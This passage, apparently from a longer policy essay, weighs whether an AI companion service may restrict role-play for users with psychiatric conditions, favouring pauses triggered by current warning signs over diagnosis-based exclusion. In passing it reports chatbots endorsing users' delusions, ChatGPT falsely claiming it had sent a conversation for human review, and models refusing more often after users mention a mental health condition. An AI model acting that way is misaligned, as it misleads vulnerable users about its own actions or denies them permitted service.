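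The chats hold more health data than any label. Long-memory role-play works by storing what users confide, so the service may keep a record that a user believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts even if Rule C's software does not. The company can set the memory not to save statements that match the list, and let users see and erase what it has saved.

A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve the relevant evidence, so it should set its deletion schedule in advance and apply it to everyone, or it may appear to have destroyed evidence. A company also needs to keep what it has reported to the police about a threat.

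If the system forgets each conversation, Rule C also cannot catch a belief that builds up over many short ones. One compromise is to keep a tally of signs for a few weeks on the user's own device, where the user can clear it, though a user deeply attached to the belief might do so.

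## Whether restriction by psychiatric status is fair

In parts of the United States, the companion service could probably use Rule A, its question about diagnoses at sign-up, without legal consequences. That would not make the rule fair to the people it turns away. Its defenders mainly cite the duty to protect vulnerable people, while its critics mainly cite adults' right to choose for themselves and be judged as individuals.

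### What a company owes vulnerable users

People owe more care to those they know to be vulnerable, and the companion service knows that some of its users will lose touch with reality. *The Problem of Atypicality* (Journal of Medical Ethics, 2025) gives a reason to consider psychiatric patients separately. A language model's replies reflect patterns across a whole population, so they usually suit a typical reader, but the same words may be dangerous to a patient who interprets language unusually. Most people would not be troubled if a character told them that the stars were watching over them tonight, but a user who already thinks he is being watched might be. A company therefore cannot show that its chatbot is safe for patients by testing it on everyone else.

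Taking more care need not mean refusing service. In *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1964), workmen had guarded a trench in a pavement with a long-handled hammer that sighted people could easily see. John Haley, who was blind, tripped over it and lost his hearing in the fall. The House of Lords held that the board should have allowed for blind pedestrians, since it could expect some to pass. The board's duty was to put up a better barrier, and nobody would have thought it fair to keep blind people off the pavement instead. For the companion service, the nearest equivalent is a character that stops endorsing delusions.

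Doctors sometimes withhold a treatment because of a diagnosis. American prescribing information lists schizophrenia as a reason not to give travellers mefloquine, a drug that prevents malaria, because the drug can cause psychiatric reactions. Hardly anyone considers this status-based rule unfair. But the rule is based on evidence about mefloquine, and researchers have no such evidence about AI role-play.

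The psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman argues in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* that regulators should evaluate AI in mental health care like any other treatment, including whether it provokes psychosis. Such testing could identify real contraindications. Alison Darcy, whose company built the therapy chatbot Woebot, describes in the same collection a process for excluding unsuitable people before they start. Woebot also had a safety committee, with a clinical psychologist and physicians, to oversee reports of harm, whereas Rule A would exclude people without such oversight.

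Some psychiatrists want a much broader restriction. According to *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, Keshavan and colleagues (2026) support generative AI for people with serious mental illness only as a supplement to care, under a clinician's supervision. Daniel Barron, another contributor to the academy's collection, argues that safety depends on the task, which is a reason to doubt so general a rule. The danger of late-night role-play, for example, doesn't justify stopping someone from using a chatbot to write an invoice.

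### Whose choice it is

Restricting people for their own good is paternalism, which can be hard or soft. John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. A bystander who doesn't have time to warn him may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the man knows about the danger and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist lets him go, while a hard paternalist may still stop him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines soft paternalism as the view that the state may interfere only when it needs to find out whether the person is acting voluntarily and with knowledge of the facts.

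Joel Feinberg's *Legal Paternalism* (1971) takes the soft view that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when a brief intervention is needed to find out whether it is. Misinformation and clouded judgment both make a choice less voluntary, and someone in acute psychosis may be affected by both. A user who believes that his AI character is a living prisoner has not really chosen to play a game with software. Feinberg's principle would allow someone to interrupt him and check whether he understands what he is doing, but it would not allow Rule A, which overrides the choices of people who do understand.

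The company could reply that Feinberg was writing about criminal law, and that declining to sell something is not coercion. A bartender, for example, may refuse a drunk customer. That is true, but the bartender is responding to how drunk the customer is at the time, and few people would defend a bar that turned away everyone who had ever been treated for alcoholism.

A defender of Rule A could also reject Feinberg's limit. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* disputes it, and most people accept some hard paternalism, such as seat belt laws. But seat belts burden drivers very little and demonstrably save their lives, whereas nobody has shown that losing role-play benefits a user who is well.

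Standards of decision-making capacity support the same conclusion. According to *Eating and drinking interventions for people at risk of lacking decision-making capacity*, most US jurisdictions look for four abilities: appreciating one's situation, understanding the relevant information, reasoning about risks and benefits, and communicating a choice. For role-play, the relevant information is brief: the character is software, it tends to agree with the user, some people have come to believe in such characters, and the user can stop at any time.

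A student in a first psychotic episode might repeat all of that correctly and still be unable to appreciate it, because she thinks her own character is the exception. Someone would have to talk to her to discover this, since neither a consent form nor a question about diagnoses would detect it.

### Judging one person by a group

If researchers did establish that people with schizophrenia run several times the usual risk with role-play, Rule A would be a generalization with some truth in it. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defends such generalizations in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). For example, most pit bulls never attack anyone, but the breed can still be more dangerous than the average dog. Schauer also argues that individual tests rely on generalizations too. An airline that replaces a fixed retirement age with a reflex test still judges each pilot by how people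 with similar scores usually perform.

Schauer's argument applies to Rule C too. When the service pauses a chat because the user says that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, it is relying on what such statements usually mean. Since both rules generalize, a critic of Rule A has to show that it generalizes badly, or that there is something wrong with this particular generalization.

The first criticism is fairly easy to make, because present symptoms seem to predict trouble better than a diagnosis does. On the second, Deborah Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that a distinction is wrong when it demeans people, meaning that it treats them as having less moral worth than others. Whether it does so depends on history and social context, not on the motive or the accuracy of the statistics. For example, a head teacher can seat pupils by surname without demeaning anyone,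 but not by race.

Psychiatric status has the kind of history that concerns Hellman. In *Promoting human rights in mental healthcare*, Stavert and Szmukler (2023) argue that conventional mental health laws express two old stereotypes: that people with a mental disorder cannot make sound judgments and that they are dangerous. Rule A relies on the first stereotype, and its sign-up page would repeat it even to applicants who had not yet told anyone about their symptoms. The company would say the page expresses concern, and Hellman's test does not easily settle what a practice expresses when people sincerely disagree.

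Benjamin Eidelson's account in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) depends less on social meaning. He argues that treating people as individuals requires giving reasonable weight to the available evidence of how they have chosen to live. Statistics are acceptable as long as they don't displace that evidence. Rule A gives no weight to the teacher's six stable years on medication.

Under Eidelson's standard, the more a company wants to treat users as individuals, the more it has to read about them. A company that studied the teacher's old chats before deciding would respect her individuality but intrude on her privacy. Rule C limits that intrusion because the company examines only the current chat and lets the user answer.

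The burden of a restriction also matters. By the rough estimate from the Danish hospital records, excluding every psychiatric patient would restrict about 70 people for each one harmed. If those 70 lost only an amusement and the rule spared the other person a psychotic relapse, it might be justified. The rule is also less unfair than a gun ban that burdens patients to protect strangers, because the people it protects are patients too.

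But many of the 70 would lose a source of support as well as entertainment. Papercuts' *Lawmakers want to stop ChatGPT from checking that mole* cites a study in which 12.8% of US adults had gone without counselling they needed in the past month, rising to 25.2% of those who screened positive for depression or anxiety. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* reports that 30 of more than 1,000 surveyed users of the companion chatbot Replika said it had helped them avoid suicide. These are users' own accounts, so they do not prove that the chatbot saved anyone.

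People without other help are also the most exposed to a chatbot's mistakes (Undark, 2025). Tech Policy Press' *We Need Political Philosophy for Mental Health Chatbots* argues that benefits to many users cannot justify the worst outcomes falling on a few whom nobody consulted. That principle equally supports the family of a user who died and the isolated patient whom a company excludes without asking any patients what they want.

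### The dispute over Article 12

Article 12 of the UN disability convention guarantees equal legal capacity, which is the power to hold rights and to make decisions that the law recognises. In its *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities distinguishes legal capacity from mental capacity, meaning a person's decision-making skills.

The committee rejects three grounds on which states take away legal capacity: a diagnosis, a decision with bad consequences, and poor decision-making skills. England's Mental Capacity Act is based on the third. The committee objects that states apply tests of these skills in a discriminatory way, and that the tests depend on being able to measure the inner workings of a mind. It wants states to help people decide instead of deciding for them, and to respect their right "to take risks and make mistakes".

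Many psychiatrists consider the committee's reading dangerous. Appelbaum (2016), in *Protecting the Rights of Persons With Disabilities*, writes that under it families could not stop a relative in a manic phase from spending a lifetime's savings, and doctors would have to respect a delirious patient's refusal of treatment for pneumonia. He argues that a distinction based on a relevant factor, such as a delusion about the treatment, is not discrimination, and that ignoring a disability can itself be discriminatory. He concedes that the drafters may have intended this reading.

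The World Psychiatric Association's *WPA Position Statement on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2017) defends involuntary treatment only if there are narrow criteria, a hearing, a lawyer, a right of appeal and regular review. Appelbaum later wrote that governments should ignore the UN disability convention where it conflicted with common sense. ENUSP (2019), a European network of users and survivors of psychiatry, accused him of asking governments to ignore international law.

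*Mental health law and the UN Convention* sets out a possible compromise, a "fusion law" that would apply one capacity test to everyone, whatever their diagnosis. The law would not depend on psychiatric status, but it would keep a test that the committee rejects. Governments remain divided. In January 2026 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly unanimously rejected a draft treaty on involuntary psychiatric measures. Heuwing argues in *A Vote Against Making Things Worse* (2026) that the vote leaves the underlying conflict unresolved. In August, Ireland told the committee that it would keep letting others decide for disabled people when "necessary" (The Irish Times, *Ireland will retain substitute decision-making for disabled people when 'necessary', UN told*, 2026).

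The arguments about legal capacity also apply to losing a chatbot feature, though the two losses are not the same. Neither side's arguments support Rule A, since the committee objects to restricting people because of a diagnosis and the psychiatrists defend restrictions only after someone has assessed the individual. The two sides would disagree about a rule that restricted users whom a clinician had found to lack capacity.

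### A bookkeeper with schizophrenia

One hypothetical user is a 45-year-old bookkeeper who has had schizophrenia since his twenties. Medication has kept him well for eight years, though he occasionally hears a voice, which he recognises as a symptom. By day he uses the companion service to draft emails to clients. In the evenings he uses it for role-play, as the navigator of a cargo ship in a story he has been developing with the same AI character for two years. He lives alone and sees his psychiatrist for 20 minutes every three months.

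Someone who wanted to withhold the story from him could point out that schizophrenia often relapses, that he might not notice a relapse beginning, and that nobody else sees him often enough to notice. The character remembers everything he says and agrees with most of it. If he came to believe the ship was real, he could lose his clients, his home or his life, and missing a few hours of entertainment would seem minor by comparison.

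But he knows more about the danger than most users do. He can explain that the character is software, and he recognizes that the voice he hears is not real every time he hears it. In the London study of in-patients, hallucinations were not linked to incapacity. Eidelson would have the company weigh evidence like his two years of uneventful use. He would also lose most of his daily conversation along with the story, and more isolation is unlikely to help him stay well.

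Withholding the story because of his diagnosis would therefore be unfair. The company should explain the risk to him as it does to everyone. If a good study later found that role-play doubled the relapse rate in stable patients, he would be entitled to know that. A soft paternalist would then leave the decision to him but a hard paternalist might not, so in that case the two views could lead a company to different rules.

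Suppose he is relapsing, has stopped his medication, and is writing at four in the morning that the ship is real and that someone has taken its crew. A relapsing patient may rely on a chatbot more as it becomes riskier for him. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old in a first psychotic episode who had improved little after six weeks of medication. He went from a few hours a day of gaming and social media to spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

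A temporary pause is fair here because there is now good reason to doubt that the bookkeeper understands what he is doing. The same pause would be fair for someone with no diagnosis who wrote the same things.

How the company restricts the service also matters. Psychiatric Times (2025) describes a 35-year-old man with severe mental illness who became convinced that his chatbot companion had been "killed". He attacked his mother when she tried to intervene, and the police shot him. The company should therefore tell the bookkeeper that his character and story are saved, and leave his work emails unaffected. Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, warn that ending a conversation abruptly or reciting a helpline number can deepen a distressed person's shame, so the notice should also offer him a person to talk to.

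The service might keep the feature available to everyone but alter its replies, so that the character declines to agree that the ship is real. If it does so with every user, the bookkeeper has little to complain about, although the novelist may find her paranoid narrator harder to write. If it does so only with users who have mentioned schizophrenia, he gets a worse version of the feature. He might ask for a scene in which the radio picks up a strange signal and be advised to see his doctor. Each such reply may be a minor annoyance, but over time the service treats him as a patient in the one place where he is a navigator. Language models may already do something like this without being told to, since one experiment suggested that some refuse more often after a user mentions a mental health condition.

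### Limits a user sets in advance

The bookkeeper could also decide, while well, what should happen if he relapses. *Delusions by design?* recommends digital advance statements for people with psychotic disorders. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) describes a related "digital safety plan", which a patient and a clinical team write together. It covers how the patient's thinking may change early in a relapse and how the chatbot should respond, partly in the patient's own instructions.

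Psychiatrists have debated a stronger version since the 1970s. A self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, tells clinicians to treat a person during a future episode even if the person then refuses. The name comes from Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. As *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains, Dutch law provides for such directives, and people cannot revoke them in the circumstances they wrote them for.

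*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed written answers from 565 people in the UK with bipolar disorder. The directives were favoured by 82% and rejected by 12%. Of the supporters, 89% said that illness distorted their thinking or decisions, while 40% of the 65 opponents said that their thinking when unwell was still valid. The sample came from a charity's mailing list, fewer than 6% of those contacted completed the survey, and the question opened with the statement that some people thought the directives were a good idea. The question was also about care plans, so the results show only that many patients want to bind themselves in some settings.

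Ethicists disagree about when such a directive should take effect. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that clinicians would usually enforce one while the patient was probably still legally competent, so the patient's earlier choice would override a later one they were entitled to make. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* instead proposes a model that binds people only once an assessment finds that they have lost capacity. The UN committee wants the person to state in the directive when it starts and stops applying, with no capacity assessment.

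A chatbot company can follow the committee's approach more easily than a hospital can. The bookkeeper could ask the service to switch off role-play for three days and show him a note he wrote to himself if he writes after midnight three nights running or says that the ship is real. He could cancel the limit at any time, but the cancellation would take effect after 72 hours. If he had merely changed his mind, he would lose three evenings of a story, a tiny loss compared with forced treatment. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes interference that holds people to their own values from interference that imposes someone else's, and this limit is clearly the first kind.

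An advance limit would be fair only if the company offered it to everyone and required it of no one. Britain's GAMSTOP scheme works this way for online gambling. Anyone can block themselves from licensed sites for six months, a year or five years without proving an addiction, but they cannot cancel early. If the companion service required an advance limit from users who reported schizophrenia, it would be enforcing Rule A, even if those users had agreed to the limit.

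### Telling users or restricting them silently

A company can restrict people without telling them, for example by making a character duller or showing a message that role-play is unavailable. Telling them may further frighten someone who already fears surveillance, because he would learn that software has read and judged his messages. It may also teach others which phrases to avoid. Medicine recognises a similar exception to disclosure. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court accepted that a doctor may withhold information about a risk if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health, and warned doctors not to abuse the exception.

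Silent restriction by software would be abuse on a large scale. No clinician would have judged that the truth would harm the particular person being restricted. Under Rule B, most of the people secretly restricted would have been flagged by mistake, and none of them could object, so the company would never receive the complaints that might reveal the mistake. The bookkeeper could not move to another service or tell his psychiatrist what had happened. He might come to suspect, correctly, that a company was secretly changing what he saw because of his illness, and anyone who reassured him that it wasn't would be mistaken.

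Darcy treats users' understanding of what a product is, and of its limits, as a safety matter. Woebot repeatedly told people that it was software and that no human was reading their messages as they typed. A pause notice can be just as plain and truthful without describing or diagnosing the user, for example, "Role-play is paused until tomorrow because of this message." Even if a user learns to avoid phrases that trigger a pause, the safeguard still partly works because the company can check the character's replies.

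A company can more easily justify withholding information from a user who makes a credible threat to kill someone, because telling him that it has called the police could endanger the person he threatened. This justification lasts only as long as the danger, and it applies whether or not he has a mental disorder.

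## Writing a restriction and reviewing it

A provider drafting a restriction and a regulator or court reviewing it can work through the same steps in the same order. At each step the provider records its choice, the alternatives it considered and why it rejected them. The reviewer can then check those reasons instead of guessing them from what the software does.

### State the harm and the evidence

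The claim "Role-play is unsafe for vulnerable users" is too vague to test. The companion service could instead write that some users come to believe a role-play character is a real being, and that this belief leads them to lose sleep, spend money or put someone in danger. Because the belief grows during conversation, a diagnosis seems like an odd trigger for the restriction.

The company has several sources of evidence. Published research costs nothing, but nobody seems to have compared role-play with ordinary chat among people with a disorder. Incident reports concern the company's own product, but they come mostly from people who complained or whose families did. A controlled study would provide the best evidence but take the longest. The company can reasonably begin with weaker evidence if it admits the weakness and sets a date when the restriction will end unless better data are available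 by then.

A reviewer should check that the company wrote this statement before it adopted the rule, because a justification that first appears in reply to a lawsuit deserves suspicion.

### Change the feature for everyone first

A session limit works without reading anyone's messages, but it would interrupt a night worker's harmless story and miss a belief that develops over sessions of twenty minutes a day. OpenAI uses milder versions for teenagers, with more frequent break reminders and quiet hours that parents can set. The companion service could let adults set quiet hours for themselves.

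Less flattering replies would reach everyone, but they are harder to measure than a time limit, and some users will like the character less.

Researchers recommend in Stanford's policy brief that chatbots clearly affirm that they are not sentient. This is awkward in fiction, where a character such as a ship's captain wouldn't say that she is software. The company could let the chatbot stay in character within the story but make it answer plainly when a user sincerely asks whether the character is real. The chatbot will sometimes mistake a scripted question for a sincere one, which spoils one line of the story.

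The company can test these changes by running the same scripted conversations through the old and new versions, including long ones in which a simulated user gradually develops a delusion. It should set the pass mark beforehand. If Rule A worked as well as Connecticut's reporting of gun records, it would prevent about 2% of the harm, so a change to the replies that prevented 3% would do better and exclude nobody. A reviewer should ask for the test results before considering the restriction.

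### Choose the trigger, the measure and the duration

If serious harm remains, the company needs a trigger for the restriction. Asking users about diagnoses is easy, and software that infers a disorder can find people who have never seen a doctor, but neither gives the user anything specific to dispute. If the trigger is a warning sign in the current chat, the company can show the user the message, and the user can explain it. A limit that users set for themselves in advance is narrower still, but it protects only people who expected to need it, so it can supplement Rule C but not replace it.

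The company must also decide what to do when its software gives an uncertain result. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* describes giving users the under-18 version when OpenAI is not confident of their age. That is sensible for age, because an adult can prove their age. People cannot prove in the same way that they are not deluded, and psychosis is rare, so the same default would restrict many healthy people for each person it protected. When the result is uncertain, the companion service should leave role-play on and check with the user.

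Rule C's question to the user resembles the follow-up step in a facial age check. *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), from Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, explains the "challenge age", most often 21. Anyone the software estimates to be younger must pass another check before the service treats them as over 18. The equivalent under Rule C is a question asked outside the story: "Is this part of your story?" The novelist says yes and carries on writing. A user who believes that the crew has really vanished will often say no. Some will falsely say yes, but the company can still check what the character says to them.

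The possible measures range from a more careful reply to a call to the police. Weak evidence can justify a careful reply because it burdens the user so little. Pausing role-play for an evening breaks up a long session, though it may leave the user alone with the belief. Suspending the account would also stop the bookkeeper with schizophrenia from drafting his work emails. Telling a relative might bring help that no software can give, but the company cannot take the message back. The company should therefore start with a careful reply and go further only if that fails, unless there is a credible threat to someone's life, which should go to a human reviewer at once.

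A pause can last for a fixed time, until a reviewer lifts it, or until the user provides some proof. A fixed pause may end while the person is still ill. A reviewer can adapt the pause to the person, but it continues indefinitely if nobody reviews the case. Requiring proof puts the burden on the person least able to meet it. A fixed time is the best choice for Rule C, and a new pause should require a new message.

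Short blocks can be easy to get around. *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a report by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, on the country's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, describes how some platforms responded when a child gave their real age. They blocked the child for only a few hours, so the child could return the next day with a false birth date. This is a problem for a rule meant to keep someone out, but Rule C is meant to interrupt a conversation, which it does even if the user returns the next day.

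### Tell the user

The notice should say what has stopped, which message caused it, when role-play returns and how to object. OpenAI sends both an email and a prompt when it moves an account into its teen version. For Rule C, a notice inside the app is safer because a partner or parent may read the user's email.

The notice should also come from the service and not from the character, which might promise to "speak to the team" about a pause and would then leave the user waiting for an answer that will never come. ChatGPT falsely assured Allan Brooks that it had sent his conversation for human review, and Adler describes another distressed user who believed that it was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. Adler recommends giving a chatbot an up-to-date list of its own features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly.

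### How existing appeal systems perform

The most evidence on appeals comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets users complain to an online platform for free and then go to an independent dispute body. These rights cover platforms that spread posts to the public, so they probably don't cover a private role-play chat. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally.

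Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, found that the largest platforms reversed their decisions in 39% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they reported outcomes in the second half of 2025. The rate was 9.6% for YouTube and 46% for TikTok. These figures show that a second review often changes the result, but they are not error rates for all decisions, because people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal and the platforms are judging themselves.

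Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers a year of decisions by one of the independent bodies. When the centre could read a post that a platform had removed, it disagreed with the removal 52% of the time. Losing a chatbot feature is more like an account suspension than a post removal, and the system barely worked for suspensions. The centre accepted more than 5,000 disputes about them but received the relevant content in fewer than 150, and it overturned the suspension in 35% of those. Platforms often said they could not find the post, or sent only the text of the user's profile.

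When a platform sends nothing, the centre decides for the user by default. The platform does not have to comply, and the centre often doesn't learn whether it did. Maynard reports that platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that outside bodies decided in the same half-year. At Appeals Centre Europe, 72% of decisions were defaults, and counting those as losses gives platforms a loss rate of 88%. Maynard's figure therefore probably reflects missing evidence more than bad moderation.

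Platforms cite privacy as one reason for withholding evidence. YouTube told Courthouse News that it would not share user data with the centre without an agreement that complied with EU privacy law, though it has since begun sending some content. The companion service would face the same conflict if it promised to keep little data. Speed would also be a problem, because the centre takes 65 days on average and a Rule C pause lasts one evening.

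Services handle appeals against mistaken age checks even less consistently. Of the 32 services Ofcom questioned, only six supplied figures on how many appeals they upheld. Many offered no appeal, and in some cases users could only retry the method that had failed. Ofcom wants services to offer appeals, track what share succeed and investigate if that share is high.

OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a better process. An adult mistaken for a minor keeps a working account. Persona, the outside company that verifies their age, deletes their ID or selfie within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age. But TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* quotes a user who would rather delete their account than send a selfie. Asking for a psychiatrist's letter would probably put off many more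 people.

### Review and restoration

The company has to plan its appeals before launch. Rule B might wrongly flag 99,930 users in a week. If all of them appealed and each case took 20 minutes, reviewers would need about 33,300 hours, which is full-time work for about 830 people. Most users would not appeal, which would save money but leave the mistakes in place.

The company can instead limit pauses to the number whose appeals its staff can review. Fifty reviewers can handle 6,000 such appeals a week. If one in ten paused users appeals, the service can pause at most 60,000 people a week, or 0.6% of its users, and it has to keep the list of signs strict enough to stay within that limit.

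In-house staff can review a restriction within hours and know the product, but they are judging their employer's decision. Clinicians are better at recognising a relapse, though they may end up diagnosing someone they have never met. An outside body is the most credible and the slowest. Trained staff who can consult a clinician would suit evening pauses, and an outside reviewer would suit closed accounts. If staff miss the deadline, the pause should end automatically, which would help the user more than a default decision that a platform can ignore.

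The company can adapt the seven questions in the gun case *United States v. Rose* into a review form.

| What the judges wanted to know about Rose | What goes on the company's form |
|---|---|
| Why the court committed him | The company names the sign and shows the message |
| Whether his condition is lasting, and whether treatment worked | Nothing |
| Why the hospital released him | The company states when the pause ends |
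| What a recent professional evaluation found | Nothing, unless the user chooses to mention one |
| Whether he takes any medication he needs | Nothing |
| What he told the benefits agency | Nothing |
| What the agency found about his condition | Nothing |

Officials decided to begin and end Rose's commitment, and the company likewise decides to begin and end a restriction. It should therefore explain both decisions, in more detail than the ticked boxes on his commitment order. The user then needs to answer only three questions: what did you mean by this message, was it part of a story, and would you like to talk to a person?

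Reviewers should not ask about treatment, even though knowing that someone had stopped their medication last week would help them judge the message. The company could not check the answer. Rose told a court officer that he had been diagnosed with four conditions, but the judges had no medical documents to confirm it and were unsure he had understood the diagnoses. Asking would also bring psychiatric status back into a rule designed to avoid it. Users may volunteer the information, but the reviewer should not store it or penalize anyone for withholding it.

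Users should get role-play back when the pause ends, without having to apply. The companion service should not copy Indiana's procedure for restoring gun rights, in which a judge considers the applicant's psychiatric and criminal records, evidence of reputation and a recent evaluation. If the service closes an account over a credible threat, it should name a date, perhaps six months away, when the user can return unless the company has evidence of newer threats. Permanent closure is easier to defend when someone has used the service to harm another person.

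### Keep little and publish the errors

The company needs the matching message until the pause and any appeal are over, and can then delete it. A user who wants an outside opinion can download the notice, which includes the message, and send it to the reviewer. This avoids YouTube's difficulty, because users are sharing their own data.

Companies seldom publish how often their screening is wrong. Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT's age software misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. Users should be able to get such figures from the company itself. The companion service should publish the number of pauses for each sign on its list, the share that users contested, the share that reviewers reversed and how long the reviews took.

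Counting reversals leaves out errors affecting people who never objected, so reviewers should also read a random sample of pauses from users who agreed to such reviews when they switched on role-play. A sample of 400 would estimate the error rate among those users to within about five percentage points. Missed cases are harder to count because a random sample of 10,000 users would include only about seven with signs of psychosis or mania. Scripted conversations are the practical substitute, although real users are less predictable. The Stanford brief recommends giving external auditors access to the models, and an auditor could run the scripts without seeing anyone's chats.

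OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, on violence prevention, in early 2027, according to Constantin. Figures on how many pauses and bans were reversed would let readers judge how well OpenAI's conduct-based rules work.

### The decision file for Rules A, B and C

| | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the trigger | None that a diagnosis makes role-play more dangerous | None that an inferred disorder does, and about 94% of flags are wrong | Chatbots answer delusional statements badly, and delusions build up in long chats |
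| Less restrictive option | Rule C | The same software, checking the character's messages | A more careful reply |
| When it ends | No set end | When someone revises the inference | The next day |
| What the user can dispute | Only their own diagnosis | An opinion about their mind | One message |
| What the company stores | A diagnosis | An inferred disorder | A message and an end time, both temporary |
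| Decision | Reject | Reject | Adopt for six months |

The best argument for Rule A is that it takes effect before a user's first conversation. The company can get part of that benefit by explaining the risk to every new user and offering everyone an advance limit. The file should record that the company would reconsider if a good study found that role-play harmed people with a particular disorder even when they were well and the company had made the feature safer.

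Rule B might apply to the student, but the company would reconsider it only if tests on ordinary conversations showed that most flags were correct, and if flagged people did worse with role-play than without it.

Rule C goes ahead on these terms:

1. The published list covers threats to others and escalating delusional beliefs of any kind, including world-saving discoveries and secret missions.
2. Before pausing a chat over a belief, the service asks whether the message is part of the story.
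3. The pause covers role-play only and ends at noon the next day.
4. Staff answer an objection within three hours, or the pause ends.
5. After three pauses in 14 days, a trained member of staff contacts the user before the service can impose another. The company keeps the count for those 14 days without the reasons.
6. A possible threat goes straight to a reviewer, who can close the account or call the police.
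7. The rule expires after six months unless the company has evidence that pauses help.

To get that evidence, the company can ask users to join a trial when they switch on role-play. The service would randomly assign those who agree to either a pause or a reply that questions the belief. If delusional statements recurred within two weeks for 30% of one group and 25% of the other, about 1,250 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company should also ask participants how they are, because some may have learned which phrases to avoid.

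Under these terms, the teacher with bipolar disorder never encounters the restriction, and the novelist answers one question. The student may lose role-play for an evening and is offered a conversation with a person. The case of the man who threatens his former partner goes to a reviewer immediately.

### Common failures

A list of signs can turn into a test for a diagnosis as staff add to it. The company can detect this by adding a sentence such as "I take lithium" to its scripted chats and checking whether the addition triggers more pauses.

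Some pauses never end because the software keeps renewing them. The average pause can be 18 hours even if fifty people have been locked out for months, so the company should report its longest pauses. It should also check that a new message prompted each renewal.

Few people will use a review process that demands medical records, so it will look successful. A low appeal rate combined with many forms abandoned at the upload page suggests that the requirement is deterring people. eSafety found something similar when platforms required parents to provide a lawyer's letter to report their own child's account, and concluded that such barriers had probably prevented many reports.

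Companies may also punish people for appealing too often. Maynard counted 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in half a year, nearly all at YouTube. If someone in a psychotic episode sends forty objections in a night, a member of staff should reply.

Finally, users may hide their symptoms. One sign might be a sharp drop in matching messages just after the company announces the rule, with no drop in calls for help or in complaints from families. Australian campaigners and experts similarly worried that children would stop reporting abuse if they could lose their accounts by complaining. eSafety therefore told children that it would not reveal to platforms that a complainant was under 16, and it saw no noticeable fall in reports. The companion service can copy this by separating its crisis support from Rule C, so that nobody loses role-play for asking for help.
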